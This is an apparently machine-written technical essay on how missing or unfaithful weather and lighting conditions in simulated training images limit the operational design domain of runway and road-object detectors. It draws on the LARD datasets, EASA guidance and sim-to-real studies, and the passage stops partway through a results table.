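# How gaps in simulated training images restrict where vision systems may operate

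## Operating domains, simulated images and the link between them

A vision system consists of one or more cameras and a program that works out what the images show. Aircraft developers want such systems to find the runway during a landing, and car makers use them to find pedestrians, other vehicles and lane markings. The core of the program is a machine-learning model. Engineers adjust a very large set of numbers in the model until it gives the right answers on many example images, rather than writing explicit rules for what a runway looks like.

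Training images can come from a simulator instead of a camera. Simulators produce images of runways and streets cheaply and in large numbers. Research on runway detection relies heavily on such images, which *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) attributes to the shortage of open collections of real aerial images. But simulators render some conditions better than others. One that produces convincing images of a sunny airport may offer no fog, or only unrealistic fog. Nobody then knows how well a model trained on its images works in real fog, and somebody has to decide whether an aircraft or a car may rely on the model there. The cautious decision is to prohibit its use in fog until there is better evidence.

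### The conditions a system is for, and the conditions it will meet

Any such decision needs a written statement of the conditions the system is for, which engineers call the operational design domain, or ODD. The term comes from the car industry. SAE International, a standards body for engineers, introduced it in SAE J3016, which also sets out the levels of driving automation. The ODD is the set of operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, lists these conditions in a note: environment, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only inside a defined area, only in daylight, and at no more than 25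 mph.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the definition for aircraft in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024). EASA attaches the ODD to the "AI/ML constituent", the part of a larger system that contains the trained model, whereas SAE attaches it to the driving system or feature. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the two definitions and links EASA's change to the requirements that an ODD at this level puts on both the training images and the images the model will receive in service. EASA uses a separate term, the operational domain, for the system as a whole, and the model's ODD may be narrower than that. In EASA's example, the model has stricter weather limits than the system around it. Some other function then has to deliver a safe output in the conditions that the operational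 domain includes but the model's ODD does not.

Because a model receives pixels rather than a description such as "mist", Cappi and colleagues translate the ODD into an image-level ODD, which is defined by properties of the image. Weather becomes a range of contrast and brightness, and the geometry of the landing becomes the set of positions the runway can occupy in the picture. Geometry was easier to translate because the landing approach already had exact limits (for instance, from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles out, and within 4 degrees to either side), while weather had none as precise. Cappi and colleagues ask for a justification of each translation, and for a distribution as well as a range, since the weather at Toulouse differs from the weather at Montreal.

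ISO 34503, the standard for specifying ODDs for automated road vehicles, defines the target operational domain as the real-world conditions in which a vehicle will have to operate where it is deployed (ISO, 2023). The target domain describes the environment, whereas the ODD specifies the system. ISO is not quite consistent about which is larger. It describes the target domain as "often" a superset of the ODD, but a few lines later it generally expects the ODD to be the larger, because a vehicle should be able to cope with everything in the place where it is deployed. Both cases occur. If the training images lack fog and the place of deployment has it, the target domain is larger, and ISO then requires risk mitigation for the difference.

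### How a detector learns, and how engineers score it

Training starts from labelled images. For detection, the label is a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around each object. The model predicts boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a formula called the loss measures how far the predictions are from the labels. An algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times over the whole training set. The loss is a sum over only the training images, so a condition that appears in none of them has no direct influence on the trained model.

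The landing system that Cappi and colleagues describe has three stages. The first detects the runway and draws a box around it, the second crops the image around that box and finds the runway's corners, and the third calculates the aircraft's position from those corners. If the first stage misses the runway, the other two have no input.

Engineers score a detector on test images that were not used in training. They usually decide whether a predicted box is correct by its overlap score (intersection over union), which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a runway is 100 pixels wide and 40 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels further right. The boxes share 80 × 40 = 3,200 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,200 = 4,800, which gives an overlap score of 0.67. The predicted box counts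 as a correct detection at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.75 it is a false alarm and the runway counts as missed.

Suppose a test set has four runways and the model proposes five boxes. The table lists the boxes in order of confidence, and the fourth is the displaced box from above.

| Confidence | Overlap with a true runway | Correct at 0.5? | Share correct so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.91 | yes | 1 of 1 |
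| 0.90 | 0.84 | yes | 2 of 2 |
| 0.80 | 0.00 | no | 2 of 3 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | yes | 3 of 4 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | no | 3 of 5 |

The model found three runways out of four, a detection rate of 75% and a miss rate of 25%. Average precision combines misses and false alarms in one number. Each runway the model finds scores the share of correct boxes among the box that found it and all boxes with higher confidence. A missed runway scores zero. The average is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. With the overlap threshold at 0.75, the fourth box fails, the detection rate drops to 50% and average precision drops to 0.50. At the lenient overlap threshold, the detection rate is also 50% if the operator ignores all boxes with a confidence below 0.7. Because the detection rate depends on both the overlap and confidence thresholds, it means little unless both are reported.

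Published results usually give mean average precision (mAP), which is averaged over all object classes and often over a series of overlap thresholds. One runway detector trained by Bougacha and colleagues scored 0.967 at an overlap threshold of 0.5, 0.812 at 0.75, and 0.697 averaged over a series of thresholds, all on the same test images. These figures are useful for comparing models, but deciding whether an aircraft may rely on the detector requires the miss rate at the confidence cut-off used in operation, measured in the relevant condition. Even if the detector's mAP is high, a test set without fog cannot provide its miss rate in fog.

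### Where synthetic images come from

Synthetic images have four main sources. Virtual globes such as Google Earth drape satellite and aerial photographs over a model of the terrain, and the user places an imaginary camera anywhere above it. The scenery is real, but the light and weather are mostly those of the day the photograph was taken. Bougacha and colleagues found that virtual globes cannot simulate clouds or changing weather and give only limited support for night. Flight simulators such as X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator, both of which they used, build the scene from three-dimensional models and let the user control the atmosphere and lighting. Driving simulators such as the open-source CARLA do the same for streets, with pedestrians and traffic added. Generative models learn from large collections of pictures to make new ones or alter existing ones, for example by turning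 a clear street into a snowy one.

Simulated images are quick and cheap to produce. Bougacha and colleagues needed 15 to 40 hours on ordinary hardware to generate the images from each source, and kept about 18,000 to 26,000 per source after discarding defective ones. Simulation also avoids danger, because nobody has to fly a misaligned approach or send a pedestrian in front of a car at night to get the picture. EASA prefers real-world test data but accepts synthetic additions where appropriate, giving the example of flight at or beyond the aircraft's permitted limits.

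A person labelling photographs draws every box by hand, but simulator software already has the positions of the camera and the runway corners and can calculate where the corners fall in the image. Once Bougacha and colleagues had calibrated a source, labelling all of its images took a few minutes. The calibration took considerable effort, because the same coordinates correspond to slightly different places in different tools, and an error of a few metres at one corner makes a label useless. Labels are even less reliable with generative models, because a model that repaints a scene may shift or erase the object that the old label marks.

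Despite these conveniences, simulated images introduce a sim-to-real gap, the difference between a model's performance on synthetic images and its performance on real images of the same conditions. The conditions must match because comparing simulated sunshine with real rain would mix the gap with the effect of rain. Bougacha and colleagues trained detectors on one source at a time and tested each on all the others. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on images from every other source. They compared synthetic sources with one another, so the result does not measure performance on real images. But all the images showed good weather, so differences in texture, geometry and rendering were enough to make the detector perform poorly even without fog.

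### What it takes to render fog, rain and darkness

A faithful image of bad weather needs four things modelled: the light sources, the atmosphere, the surfaces and the camera.

For fog, the atmosphere does most of the work. A standard approximation gives the colour $I$ of a pixel as

$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

where $J$ is the colour of the object in clear air, $A$ the colour of the lit fog, $d$ the distance to the object and $\beta$ the density of the fog. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the light still gets through, which makes $\beta$ about 3 divided by the visibility. Take a visibility of 1,000 metres, the conventional upper limit for fog, and the approach that Bougacha and colleagues study, which runs from 6,000 metres before the runway to 280. At 280 metres about 43% of the runway's light reaches the camera. At 1,000 metres it is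 5%, and at 6,000 metres less than one part in ten million. So the fog in a good simulation depends on the distance of every single pixel, and a uniform grey veil over the picture is wrong almost everywhere. Real fog also lies in layers and patches, which the formula with a single $\beta$ leaves out. And a simulator whose fog control is a slider from 0 to 100 gives no visibility in metres until somebody has calibrated it.

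Rain involves all four. Drops in the air dim distant objects and leave streaks in the image whose length depends on the exposure time. Wet asphalt reflects the sky and the lamps, so painted markings can lose contrast or vanish in glare. Drops on the lens or windscreen bend the light before it reaches the sensor, and a simulator that renders rain perfectly in the scene but leaves the lens dry will miss this effect. Snow mainly affects surfaces, covering the markings that a runway detector learns from.

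In darkness, lamps replace the sun as the light source, so the simulator must model their positions, strengths and beams. The camera also lengthens the exposure, which blurs anything in motion, and amplifies the weak signal along with the noise. The number of photons that reach a pixel varies at random by roughly its square root, which is about 1% of the signal for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. A darkened version of a clean daylight picture may closely match a night photograph's average brightness, but it will lack the noise, blur and lamps.

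### Absent conditions and unfaithful ones

That darkened picture has a different fault from a training set with no night images. A condition is absent if no training image represents it, and unfaithful if images represent it inaccurately in ways that affect the model.

Missing conditions are fairly easy to find, because a developer who has recorded the weather and time of day for each image can count how many images show each condition. The simulator is not always the cause of the gap. Bougacha and colleagues had two flight simulators that could produce bad weather, but still limited their ODD to optimal weather, partly because they wanted to compare all their image sources and the virtual globes could not produce bad weather.

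Counting the images for each condition does not detect unfaithful rendering. The catalogue can list several thousand images under "fog" even if the simulator renders fog wrongly. If the test images come from the same simulator, they share the error, so the model may score well on them. That score is weak evidence of performance in real fog, and it is arguably worse than no score because it reassures the developer. Checks on simple image properties may not help either. EASA warns that statistics on parameters such as brightness can be too shallow for data as complex as images, and a darkened daylight picture would pass a brightness check. Finding the fault requires real images of the same condition, or at least a physical argument about what the simulator leaves out.

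### From a missing condition to a restriction

A model's parameters come from its training images, and its scores come from its test images. If neither set contains fog, or if both contain unrealistic fog, no score supports a claim about performance in real fog. The safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, then cannot rely on those images to cover fog. Its author has to exclude fog from the permitted conditions or provide other evidence, such as tests on real images taken in fog. Similarly, under University of York guidance on autonomous vehicles, developers who cannot demonstrate enough safety within the conditions they first defined may need to define further restrictions.

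A restriction of this kind reflects missing evidence and does not prove that the model fails in fog. EASA classes the problem as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with suitable additional data. One cause it lists is that the model's data did not adequately cover the ODD.

An experiment on approach geometry in *LARD 2.0* gives some idea of how well a detector can perform beyond its training targets. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector with labels only for runways inside the ODD's approach limits, then tested it on 8,178 runways slightly outside them. It found 4,632, more than half, although it had not been trained to report such runways. A second detector, trained with labels for runways both inside and outside the limits, found 7,808. Banning the first detector's use outside the limits would have been reasonable, but it would have excluded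 thousands of runways that the detector found. These figures do not predict how a detector would perform in dense fog, which is a much bigger change than a slightly unusual angle.

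## Listing the conditions the simulator cannot supply

Nobody can restrict a system's use in fog until someone notices that the training images lack usable fog. A developer who works from memory will overlook less obvious conditions, such as a wet runway under a low sun. The search becomes systematic with an inventory, a table that lists every condition the system may meet and what the training images offer for each.

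### Building the inventory

The developer starts the inventory by describing the intended operation, before looking at any images. For a landing system, the description covers the airports, the months and hours of operation, the lowest visibility in which the operator wants to land, and the runway states the operator will accept. The developer then splits this description into attributes, each with a range or a fixed list of values. "Bad weather" is too vague to be an attribute, because two people could disagree on whether drizzle counts. Cappi and colleagues ask for parameters that a person can understand, that follow a recognised naming scheme, and that have a definite type, either a continuous quantity or a closed list.

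The next step is to work out what each value does to the image. After that, the developer records whether the simulator can render the condition, what evidence supports the rendering, and how many images contain it. Here is an invented inventory for a runway detector whose training images come from a virtual globe:

| Condition | Intended range | Effect on the image | Can the simulator render it? | Evidence of fidelity | Images |
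|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to runway | 280 to 6,000 m | runway about 140 to 7 pixels wide | yes | corner positions match surveyed coordinates | 20,000 |
| Low sun | 0 to 10° above the horizon | glare, long shadows | yes | none | 600 |
| Night | runway lamps on | dark scene, bright lamps, noise, blur | only as a darkened day scene | 50 real night photographs: lamps and noise missing | 900 |
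| Fog | visibility from 800 m | contrast falls with distance | no | not applicable | 0 |
| Wet runway | any light | reflections, faint markings | no | not applicable | 0 |

The simulated images include no fog or wet runways. They include 900 images of night, but these don't represent real night conditions accurately, which a reader could not tell from the count alone. The 600 low-sun images still need to be compared with real ones to determine whether they are accurate.

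A program can fill in the counts for synthetic images if the generator saved its settings. The scenario files of Bougacha and colleagues give the camera's position and orientation, the runway, the date and the time for every image. They don't include a weather setting, which wasn't needed because the dataset is limited to good weather, but an extension with fog would need one.

Real photographs seldom come with records of the conditions in which they were taken, so someone has to label them by hand or look up the weather afterwards. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), which sets out a design process for urban driving datasets, compares the operational design domain (ODD) that the developer defined with the ODD that the recordings cover, and uses the missing entries to plan the next recordings. It takes weather data from Open-Meteo, which derives past weather from meteorological models, so the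 data may not match the conditions at the vehicle's exact location and time. For example, if a shower wets only half a city, some images of dry streets will be labelled "rain".

### A landing system worked through

Cappi and colleagues followed most of this procedure for their landing system. They began with the geometry of a normal approach, which they call the generic landing approach cone. It contains every combination of position and orientation within six ranges:

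| Parameter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | distance along the ground to the aiming point, 300 m past the start of the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | slope of the line from the aircraft to the aiming point | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | deviation to either side of the centreline | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | nose to the left or right of the runway's heading | −10° to 10° |
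| Pitch | nose above or below the horizontal | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | tilt to either side | −10° to 10° |

At this point, the system only had to permit the landing as long as the aircraft was inside the cone. Cappi and colleagues then added restrictions because they chose an object detector as the system's first stage. A detector has difficulty telling which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on, so they allowed only situations in which the aircraft is in the approach cone of a single runway. They also required the runway to be fully visible and to have a "piano", the row of painted stripes near its start.

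Under their workflow, the team that builds the detector cannot settle such restrictions on its own. It must report them to system-level engineers, who negotiate them and change either the operating conditions or the architecture. This matters because a restriction that makes the detector easier to build can be expensive for the airline. For example, the first version of the dataset covered only single-runway airports, but airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues.

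The ODD then had to become a statement about images. The starting point was the set of all images that a camera could see during a landing, which Cappi and colleagues call unexploitable, since nobody can check a dataset against an infinite set. Geometry provided the first usable limits. For an object of width $W$ at distance $d$, facing the camera, the width in pixels is roughly

$$w = \frac{fW}{d}$$

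where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. The later images by Bougacha and colleagues are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees, so $f$ is $512/\tan 30°$, or about 887. A 45-metre-wide runway is then about 7 pixels wide at 6,000 metres and about 140 at 280 metres. Anyone can test a dataset against those numbers.

Weather is harder to express this way. Cappi and colleagues suggest ranges of contrast and brightness, but a single range would be too loose. By the fog formula in the previous section, in mist with a visibility of 5,000 metres, about 85% of the brightness difference between runway and grass remains at 280 metres and about 3% at 6,000 metres. A contrast range covering every image from this approach would have to run from 3% to 85% of the clear-air value, which would also admit a badly exposed picture of a sunny day. A useful image-level ODD for mist therefore has to state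 the contrast together with the distance.

Cappi and colleagues also sorted the contents of an image by how much a person relies on them to recognise a runway. Primary concepts are the four-sided shape, the clear edge against the surroundings and the main markings. Secondary concepts, such as a control tower or tyre marks, support the judgement but may be absent. Tertiary concepts, such as the colour of the surrounding fields, should have no influence. A fourth list contains features that count against a detection, such as cars and a central divider, which indicate a motorway. They meant the scheme for choosing parameters and checking trained models, but it also helps to rank missing conditions. Snow on the fields changes only a tertiary concept, and a good detector ought to cope with it. A lack of images with snow on the runway is a more serious gap, because that snow hides the markings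 and may hide the edge, which are primary concepts.

### Four requirements on the data

A list of conditions does not tell a developer when the images are good enough. For that, Cappi and colleagues set four data quality requirements, taking their definitions from aviation guidance:

| Requirement | What it demands | What Cappi and colleagues did |
|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | the generator's images compare well with camera images taken in real conditions | chose Google Earth Studio and left the comparison for later work |
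| Completeness | the images cover the operating conditions and scenarios of the ODD | plotted aircraft positions in the cone and airports on a world map |
| Representativeness | each parameter covers its full range with the specified distribution | compared runway positions, box shapes and box sizes in the training and test sets |
| Accuracy | labels match the true values | projected the runway corners into each image by calculation |

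The representativeness check found few images with large boxes, which occur when the aircraft is close to the runway, and Cappi and colleagues warned that this might bias the training. But the check assumes, as they state, that the test set faithfully represents the ODD, and most of the test set came from the same generator as the training set. If neither set contains rain, their distributions match and the comparison does not reveal the omission.

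When Cappi and colleagues assessed Google Earth Studio's suitability as an image source, they found that it lacked bad weather and realistic night images. They did not consider these gaps critical, so they handled them as limits at the system level, and the operational design domain (ODD) was changed to require clear daylight without clouds or precipitation. Few published operating restrictions can be traced so directly to the choice of software.

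They added that a newer version of their generator also worked with Microsoft Flight Simulator, "making this last restriction obsolete". That claim was premature because, although Flight Simulator can draw rain, someone still had to make the rainy images and compare them with real photographs, as source suitability requires.

### The LARD dataset, from one generator to five

The images in this example come from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), an open dataset that French aerospace companies and research institutes first released in 2023. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere et al., 2025) describes version 1, whose training set consists of 14,433 images from Google Earth Studio of 32 runways at 16 airports. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways at 40 other airports, plus 103 frames from videos of real landings, with the runway corners marked by hand. The downloadable collection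 contains more than 1,800 annotated real pictures.

Ducoffe and colleagues defined a sim-to-real task, in which a detector learns from synthetic images and then has to find the same runways in real footage. They published no detector scores themselves. Li, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *YOLO-RWY*, used the dataset for a broader test, without the condition that the runways be the same. They trained several detectors on the synthetic images alone and scored them on synthetic images, on ordinary real footage, and on real "edge cases". The edge cases are a hand-picked collection that includes difficult weather and light. The figures below are average precision, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95:

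| Detector | Synthetic | Real, ordinary | Real, edge cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n, a standard small detector | 0.754 | 0.586 | 0.348 |
| YOLO-RWY, their modified version | 0.760 | 0.611 | 0.413 |
| YOLO-RWY with larger test images | 0.785 | 0.744 | 0.517 |

The standard detector's score fell by 22% on ordinary real footage and 54% on the edge cases. The first loss seems to come from low image resolution rather than unrealistic rendering. When Li and colleagues doubled the test images from 640 to 1,280 pixels without retraining (last row), the score difference between synthetic and ordinary real images shrank from 0.149 to 0.041. Many of the real frames were 3,840 pixels wide, and reducing them to 640 probably left too little of a distant runway to detect. Scores on the edge cases remained much lower even at the larger size.

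Li and colleagues continued training their detector on more synthetic images together with the ordinary real ones, which raised its score on the edge cases from 0.413 to 0.579 at the smaller image size. But this score combines several difficulties into one number, so a developer cannot use it to fill in the inventory's entries for rain or night.

Version 2, by Bougacha and colleagues, has about 110,000 images from five generators. They planned 30 images for each of roughly 980 runways from every generator, or about 29,400 per source. In a 2025 conference presentation, Bougacha and colleagues gave the number left after cleaning, a total of 115,259:

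| Generator | Images kept | Approximate share of plan |
|---|---|---|
| Flight Simulator | 26,959 | 92% |
| X-Plane | 25,550 | 87% |
| Google Earth Studio | 22,762 | 77% |
| ArcGIS | 21,863 | 74% |
| Bing Maps | 18,125 | 62% |

The two flight simulators can render rain, but version 2 keeps the restriction to optimal weather. Its inventory would therefore list rain with "yes" under "can the simulator render it?" and 0 under "images".

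The five generators did allow a test of how much the source matters. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors with the same design and settings: five on one source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all five. They split the airports in half, so no test runway had appeared in training. The detector trained on all five sources had the best average score over the whole test set. Among the single-source detectors, the one trained on Google Earth Studio scored highest and the one trained on X-Plane clearly lowest. ArcGIS and Bing Maps both lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain, and a detector trained on either one did fairly well on the other's images but less well on Flight Simulator's.

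The combined detector probably leads partly because it had about five times as many training images as a single-source detector, not only because its images were more varied. The X-Plane detector's weakness is harder to explain by quantity, because X-Plane supplied more images than three of the other sources.

This result matters to anyone who adds weather later. If every night image comes from X-Plane and every day image from the virtual globes, a detector trained on the mixture learns night only with X-Plane's textures, which the evidence above suggests transfer poorly. The inventory should therefore record which generators supply each condition and give a lower fidelity rating to any condition that only one generator supplies.

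Bougacha and colleagues also trained a detector on all airports and all sources, then ran it on real cockpit video of a sunny landing at Lanzarote, an airport outside the dataset, but they gave no score. One sunny landing is a reasonable demonstration, but it cannot fill any cell of the inventory, especially not those for weather.

### When every value is present but combinations are missing

Counting images for one attribute at a time can hide large holes. Consider an invented dataset of 11,000 images with three attributes, each of which has three values:

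| Light | Precipitation | Surface | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| day | none | dry | 6,000 |
| day | rain | wet | 1,500 |
| day | snow | snow-covered | 800 |
| dusk | none | dry | 1,000 |
| night | none | dry | 1,200 |
| night | none | wet | 500 |

No image in the dataset shows rain or snowfall at night, or any precipitation at dusk. A check of single attributes would miss these gaps because every value appears somewhere in the dataset, including night in 1,700 images, rain in 1,500 and a wet surface in 2,000. The lack of rain at night matters because the combination has effects that neither condition produces alone. Each lamp creates a streaked reflection on the asphalt, and each drop on the lens turns a lamp into a bright smear.

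Pairwise coverage measures such holes. It is the number of pairs of values that occur in the dataset, divided by the number of possible pairs. Software testers have long used the general form, t-way coverage, which *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) defines as the share of all combinations of t values that a test suite contains. In the example, each two attributes can form nine pairs, which makes 27 in total. Steady rain on a dry runway is unrealistic, so 26 remain. The dataset has 5 of the pairs of light and precipitation, 6 of light and surface, and 4 of precipitation and surface:

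$$\text{pairwise coverage} = \frac{5+6+4}{26} \approx 58\%$$

*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) proposes this measure for neural network training data because checking every full combination of realistic operating conditions is infeasible. For example, ten attributes with four values each have 4^10 = 1,048,576 full combinations, but only 45 × 16 = 720 pairs of values. The measure works only if every image has a label for every attribute, so it depends on the records described earlier.

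Deciding which combinations are impossible takes judgement. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) has a human expert choose the attributes, rule out unrealistic combinations and decide which gaps are worth filling. These decisions affect the coverage score. If the developer of the invented dataset had also ruled out snow on a merely wet runway, coverage would have risen to 60% without any new images. That exclusion would have been wrong, because snow that melts as it lands leaves the runway merely wet.

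A dataset can cover every pair of conditions and still lack a dangerous combination of three. In the example, ten combinations can cover all 26 pairs without including a wet runway at night in rain. The dataset can instead pair night with rain over a snow-covered runway, night with a wet runway during snowfall, and rain with a wet runway by day. It then scores 100% without the scene that prompted the check. Checking three-way coverage would reveal the gap but require many more combinations. Keeping the pairwise check and adding a short list of larger combinations that experts consider hazardous would take less work.

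If an inventory only records whether a pair of conditions occurs, a single image of rain at night is enough to count that pair as covered. A detector learns almost nothing from one image, so a sensible inventory sets a minimum number of images and of separate locations for each pair.

Collecting more data at random does not reliably fill the gaps. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) analysed about 1,100 hours of driving on three maps, cut into 113,767 segments. About half of all the combinations of road and traffic features never occurred, including five simple pairs. The maps are part of the reason. Only one junction had a yield sign, and it was on a small side road, so dense traffic there was unlikely however long the cars drove. Runway datasets probably have similar gaps, since images of desert airports will not include snow.

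A coverage measure cannot reveal an attribute that nobody listed. If the inventory has no entry for smoke, its coverage can be perfect without any smoky images. Comparing the training images with images from the real operation can help find such omissions. *Partial Wasserstein Covering* (2021) describes a method that represents each image as a list of numbers from a pretrained network and selects images from the intended application that fill the largest gaps in the development data. In one experiment, the development data were 1,500 daytime street images and the application data were 3,000 images from both day and night. The method looks for major missing patterns, gives little weight to isolated oddities, and needs no labels for weather or light. If the training images are synthetic, however, it may select real photographs because their texture and noise differ from the synthetic images,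 as well as because they show a missing condition such as night.

### How an inventory misleads

A simulator's weather setting records what someone requested, and is weak evidence that the weather looks right. Google Earth Studio accepts a date and an hour for each image, so a file can record 11 p.m. even though the tool offers no realistic night. Google does not disclose how the software adapts satellite pictures to these settings, and Ducoffe and colleagues warn that the process may introduce synthetic biases. A developer can easily check simulated fog by placing dark panels at known distances in the scene and measuring how their contrast fades. With a visibility of 1,000 metres, contrast should halve about every 230 metres. Any other rate means the fog is wrong, but the correct rate is only one test of the atmosphere and does not check lamps, wet surfaces or drops on the lens.

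Cleaning a dataset can leave gaps in the coverage the developer planned. In LARD version 2, it removed roughly 38% of the planned Bing Maps images and 8% of the Flight Simulator images. Some camera positions lay inside a hillside or below the ground, and some runways had blurred markings or implausibly uneven surfaces. Hilly airports may therefore have lost more images than flat ones. Bougacha and colleagues also dropped 40 of the world's 300 busiest airports because the satellite images of them were too poor. The real runways there may be well painted, and an aircraft could encounter any of them in service. Unless the developer recounts the images after cleaning, separately for terrain, region and runway type, the inventory will describe the planned images rather than those that remain.

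The hardest fault to detect is an ODD that the developer wrote to match the simulator. Ducoffe and colleagues restricted their task to clear daylight, and all their images met that restriction. A clear-weather system can still be worth building. Ducoffe and colleagues note that most accidents of non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing in good weather, while airlines already have automatic landing systems for bad weather. This operational reason for the restriction would hold whichever simulator the developer used. If the reason were only that Google Earth Studio has no rain, it would no longer apply once better images were available. The inventory should record which kind of reason applies.

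The developer can write down the intended operation before choosing a simulator and store it separately from the operational design domain (ODD). The missing conditions are those listed in the intended operation but not in the ODD. If only the ODD exists, all 115,259 clear-weather images fit it, and nothing shows that fog is missing.

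## Working out what performance may be assumed in each condition

An inventory may list 900 poor images of night and none of fog, and someone then has to decide what miss rate to assume in each condition. Developers often have a score for simulated fog or real daylight and may be tempted to substitute it for the missing figure.

### Three losses that a single test can mix

Comparing simulated sunshine with real bad weather, as noted earlier, mixes the sim-to-real gap with the effect of the weather. Three comparisons separate the losses, each using the same trained detector:

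| Loss | Scores to compare | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated weather loss | simulated clear images and simulated fog | the simulator and, ideally, the scene |
| Sim-to-real gap | simulated clear images and real clear images | the weather |
| Real weather loss | real clear images and real fog | the camera and, ideally, the place |

A developer who has only the total cannot tell whether the detector performs poorly only in fog or on all real images, and these two problems require different restrictions.

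The loss from simulated weather is the easiest to isolate, because a simulator can repeat a scene exactly. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026), at the German Aerospace Center, re-rendered simulated scenes of a flying drone in rain, fog and snow, keeping the camera and drone in the same positions. They then tested drone detectors that had not trained on the new images. The miss rate rose by 15.8 percentage points in snow and 12.7 in fog, while the share of false alarms hardly changed. Since the layout of each scene stayed the same, the loss must come from its changed appearance. However, the season changed along with the weather and lighting. The clear originals show trees in full leaf, while many of the new images show autumn or winter, and snow appears only in the winter ones. Part of the loss, especially in snow, may therefore come from the season. It is also unknown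 whether real snow would raise the miss rate as much. The simulator draws no drops on the lens, and Lenhard and colleagues list the shortage of real drone images in bad weather as a main limitation.

It would be convenient if a developer could add the simulated weather loss to the sim-to-real gap and so predict performance in real bad weather. The scores of Barbato, Caligiuri and Zanuttigh (2025), in *FlyAwareV2*, show why this fails. They trained a model to label every pixel of a drone's view as road, building, vehicle and so on, using only simulated daytime images. The score is the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over five classes, in percent:

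| Test images | Score |
|---|---|
| Simulated day | 75.2 |
| Simulated night | 13.7 |
| Real day | 48.7 |
| Real day, converted to night | 21.3 |

The simulated weather loss is 61.5 points and the sim-to-real gap is 26.5. Their sum, 88 points, is more than the model's starting score.

The last row also uses artificial night images. Barbato and colleagues found hardly any drone footage in bad weather, so they used a generative model to turn daytime photographs into night scenes. Their vision model did better on these than on simulated night, perhaps because the conversion preserves the outlines of the daytime scene. The performance loss on real night footage remains unmeasured.

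### A runway detector trained on one airport at two in the afternoon

In 2021, Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues from the Swedish aircraft maker Saab and Mälardalen University made an early attempt to measure such losses for runways. In *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection*, they varied one condition at a time in the X-Plane flight simulator.

Airliners broadcast their positions by radio, and Lindén and colleagues collected the broadcasts of aircraft that approached Lisbon in January 2021. They compared several ways of turning these records into camera positions. One used the recorded positions unchanged, one shifted each position at random within a 40-metre cube, and two drew new positions from normal distributions fitted to the traffic. With each method they produced 8,000 images of Lisbon under a cloudless sky at 14:00, with the aircraft's wings level and its nose aligned with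 the runway. They trained a separate detector on each set. The detectors scored about the same on traffic from later months, though those trained on more widely scattered positions did slightly better.

Next came what they called a parameter impact scan. They took two of the detectors and tested them on new simulated images, changing one condition in each test set:

| Condition changed | Range | Effect on average precision |
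|---|---|---|
| Hour | 06:30 to 19:00 | moderate, mostly for distant runways |
| Clouds | six X-Plane categories | moderate, mostly for distant runways |
| Attitude | roll ±7°, pitch 0 to 10°, yaw ±20° | moderate, mostly at close range |
| Airport | Paris-Orly | steep fall |
| Airport | Hamad International, Qatar | fall to a fraction of the Lisbon score |

Changing the airport reduced performance most. This is unsurprising, since a detector trained only on Lisbon can learn the runway's surroundings along with the runway itself. If a weather test then uses clear images of Lisbon and foggy images of Paris, the change of airport could account for most of the difference in performance. Later work on the LARD dataset avoided part of this problem by training on many airports and testing on others, and found that changing the simulator can also reduce performance.

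Every loss in the table is between simulated conditions. Lindén and colleagues lacked sufficiently realistic sensor simulation, so they restricted the study to ordinary cameras and left out fog and night. They had planned to include rain, but discarded the rainy images because the simulator gave them the wrong textures. The parameter scan therefore provides no figure for fog, rain or night, even in simulation.

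Lindén and colleagues also had ten videos of real landings at Stockholm Skavsta, from which they took one frame per second and marked the runways by hand. A detector trained on real frames alone reached an average precision of 78.53, and one trained on synthetic images and then real frames reached 79.47. They repeated the comparison ten times with different videos held back for testing, and the improvement was not statistically significant. The same method produced significant gains for car detection, from 45.36 to 47.17 on one collection of street images and from 62.97 to 63.41 on another. Their conclusion that synthetic images always improve a model is too strong given the runway result.

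The Skavsta test does not measure the sim-to-real gap either, because both detectors had trained on real frames from the airport where they were tested. Lindén and colleagues plausibly expected synthetic images to help more at an airport missing from the real frames, but they did not test this. The *YOLO-RWY* tests described earlier come closer to measuring the gap.

### Tests in real fog, rain, snow and darkness

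Road datasets are larger and come sorted by weather, so most direct measurements of the real weather loss concern cars. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American collection. They tested the detectors on further clear images from BDD100K and on bad-weather images from ACDC, a Swiss collection. Such a part of a test set, recorded under one condition, is a condition slice. For YOLO11m, the detector with the best clear-weather score, the slices gave these results:

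| Slice | Images | Average precision over four classes | People in the images | Share of people found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
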